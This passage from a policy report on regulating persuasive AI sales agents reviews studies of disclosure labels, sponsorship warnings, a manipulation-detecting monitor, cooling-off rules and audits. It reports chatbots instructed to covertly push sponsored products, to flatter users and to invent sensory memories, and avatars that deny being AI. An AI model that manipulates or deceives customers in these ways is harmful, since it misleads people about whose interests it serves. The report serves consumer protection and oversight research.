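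These figures are for models, not finished products. A company can put a label on the screen whatever its model outputs, and an EU provider whose avatar denies being an AI is probably breaking the law. But fraudsters will add the instruction. The Commission suggests AI agents could prove their identity with electronic credentials, such as those in the EU's digital identity wallets. If all honest companies did this, a caller without credentials would look suspicious even if it sounded human.

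### Whether the label makes people harder to persuade

A customer who learns from a label that she is talking to an AI may resist persuasion less. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's original view. People who believed their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

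Tomaino attributes this to people's belief that an AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, many said that an AI has no real opinions, or has fixed ones, so there is little point in arguing with it. But arguing also helps people hold on to their own views, so someone who stops arguing with an AI because she thinks she can't change its mind may end up agreeing with it.

Few people care much about when they exercise, but customers may argue harder when their own money is involved. The chatbot in these experiments also had no known sponsor. A customer who hears "I'm the insurer's AI assistant" learns both that it is an AI and that it works for the insurer, which might make her more cautious.

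In a study of conspiracy beliefs by Esther Boissin, Thomas Costello and colleagues (2025), a language model discussed people's doubtful beliefs with them. The conversations reduced those beliefs by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. The label may have made little difference because the conversations were about evidence, which is equally good whoever presents it. The best time to exercise, by contrast, is partly a matter of taste.

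Neither result suggests that identity disclosure makes people harder to persuade, but disclosure has other benefits. It can lead people to discount simulated warmth, as it did with the partly AI-written apologies described earlier. It also defeats frauds that depend on a false identity. For example, a man is unlikely to pay for a flight for the woman courting him once he learns that she is software.

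### Telling people whose interests the AI serves

In one experiment described earlier, knowing a speaker's incentives let people detect lies almost perfectly, so telling customers about an AI's incentives should help. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose a book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

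| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

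People who saw the warning and labels chose sponsored books less often, by 5.7 percentage points, but this difference could be due to chance. With about 400 people in each group, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. Even after a 12-point fall, people would choose sponsored books more than twice as often as the 20% expected if they chose at random.

The labels may still have worked, since people can know that a book is sponsored and still want to read it. Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book was on average as good as any other, and readers lost little by ignoring the label. A label would matter more on a policy from an insurer that rejects more claims than its rivals, but this experiment can't show whether customers would heed it.

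The chatbot persuaded far fewer people when it had to hide what it was doing, so concealment reduces sales. Labelling seems to reduce them less than concealment does. That should make a labelling rule easier for companies to accept, but it is also a reason not to expect much from one.

### Warnings during the conversation

Unlike a notice at the start of a call, a warning that appears just after an attempt at influence can point out the particular sentence a customer should be wary of. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings with 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and to research a presentation for work. The chatbot did something manipulative at ten points. For example, it might flatter the user before making a suggestion, or claim to remember the smell of the bread. At another point it praised one hotel warmly and described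 its rival in a single plain sentence.

For some participants, a separate program read each exchange. When it detected manipulation, an animated dog beside the chat barked and named the suspected tactic.

Participants who got the dog's warnings went along with 53.7% of the steered suggestions, while those without the dog went along with 71.7%. Another group, who had to type a reply to the dog before continuing, went along with 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the first two. Briefing people about the tactics beforehand didn't significantly reduce compliance.

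The warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation, so people will probably need a warning again next time. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% of them flagged none of the manipulative ones, and the groups did not differ significantly in how aware of the manipulation they said they had been. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and followed the suggestions that came with flattery 77% of the time.

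Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Manipulation was also unusually common, occurring in 10 of every 28 chatbot messages. If it were rarer, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms, as happens with lie detectors. People tend to stop noticing repeated warnings, and more frequent false alarms would give them more reason to ignore these. A full test should also count how many good suggestions people reject because of false alarms.

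This monitor would be harder to use with an avatar because it read only text. It would need a transcript of the call and would miss anything conveyed by voice or face. A seller also has little reason to install a monitor that interrupts its sales pitch. Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept theirs separate from the chatbot and used an open-weight model so that a later version could run on the customer's own device.

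### Safeguards that don't depend on reading anyone's manner

If a customer has to wait a day before making a large decision, she can check what she heard, and some of the persuasion may wear off. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which temporarily blocking a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. EU consumers can already cancel most purchases made online or by phone within 14 days.

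But the right to cancel helps only people who use it. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had promoted and let participants exchange their book for a dollar, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points. Many who kept their book may have liked it. Still, a rule that a sale lapses unless the customer confirms it the next day would probably protect customers better. The avatar would have to leave them alone in the meantime, or the delay would give it another chance to persuade them. Such a rule would also inconvenience honest sellers and customers who need insurance immediately, so it makes sense only for expensive purchases.

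Checking a claim against an outside source works as well with an avatar as with a person, but people often don't do it, even when it is easy. In the Paris task, both hotels were real and had links to their Google listings, which showed that the hotel the chatbot favoured cost more and had lower ratings. People who weren't warned still followed most of the steered suggestions they received across the two tasks.

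Checking therefore has to take almost no effort. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance on an AI only when checking its answer was easier than doing the task. A regulator could require an insurer to show its claim rejection rate, taken from an official register, next to the avatar. For a phone call or a robot, the company could send the figure by text message. This works only for facts that someone independent has collected. A customer who asks a second AI instead may get the same bias, especially if both products use the same model.

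If an agent's records are open to audit, an auditor can examine thousands of its conversations, while a customer sees only one. If the agent lies in 1% of its conversations, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one with a lie (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95). The auditor can also check the agent's claims against the company's files.

An agent's instructions may be even more useful to see than its conversations. A transcript of the coding agent that steered data analysts might have looked harmless, but its instructions would have revealed the steering immediately. Salvi and colleagues point out that such systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs.

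In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council gave the EU's AI Office the power to demand that access. For the systems it supervises, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying model, the office can order companies to explain how their systems work and to keep records. It can also appoint independent auditors. The office can use these powers to investigate, but companies don't have to open their records to the public.

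Privacy is the main objection to audits. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of people rated conversations with chatbots as sensitive or highly sensitive, and a video of someone discussing her debts is surely more intrusive than a transcript. Auditors could limit the intrusion by sampling a few conversations and deleting them afterwards. Audits also come too late to protect the first customers who are deceived. Of these four measures, though, audits are probably still the best way to catch a company that changes its agent's instructions overnight, because they don't depend on customers noticing.

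**Limits on humanlike design.** A regulator could require sales agents to sound or look artificial. People would then always know they were dealing with a machine, without having to remember a notice. They would lose little evidence of honesty, because an avatar's manner provides almost none. Banning faces and voices altogether might also reduce an agent's influence, since avatars changed more choices than a text chatbot did in the shopping experiment.

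However, AI already persuades people very effectively in text, so a company could switch to text. Humanlike speech also helps some people, including those who can't read easily. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn recommend a milder approach, in which companies disclose sponsorship and persuasive aims, get consent before personalising their persuasion and give people an easy way to decline. They didn't test whether this works.

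It is also hard to decide what such a limit should cover. In their experiment, a cartoonish beluga whale, which nobody could have mistaken for a human, was at least as persuasive as the avatar of an unnamed woman.
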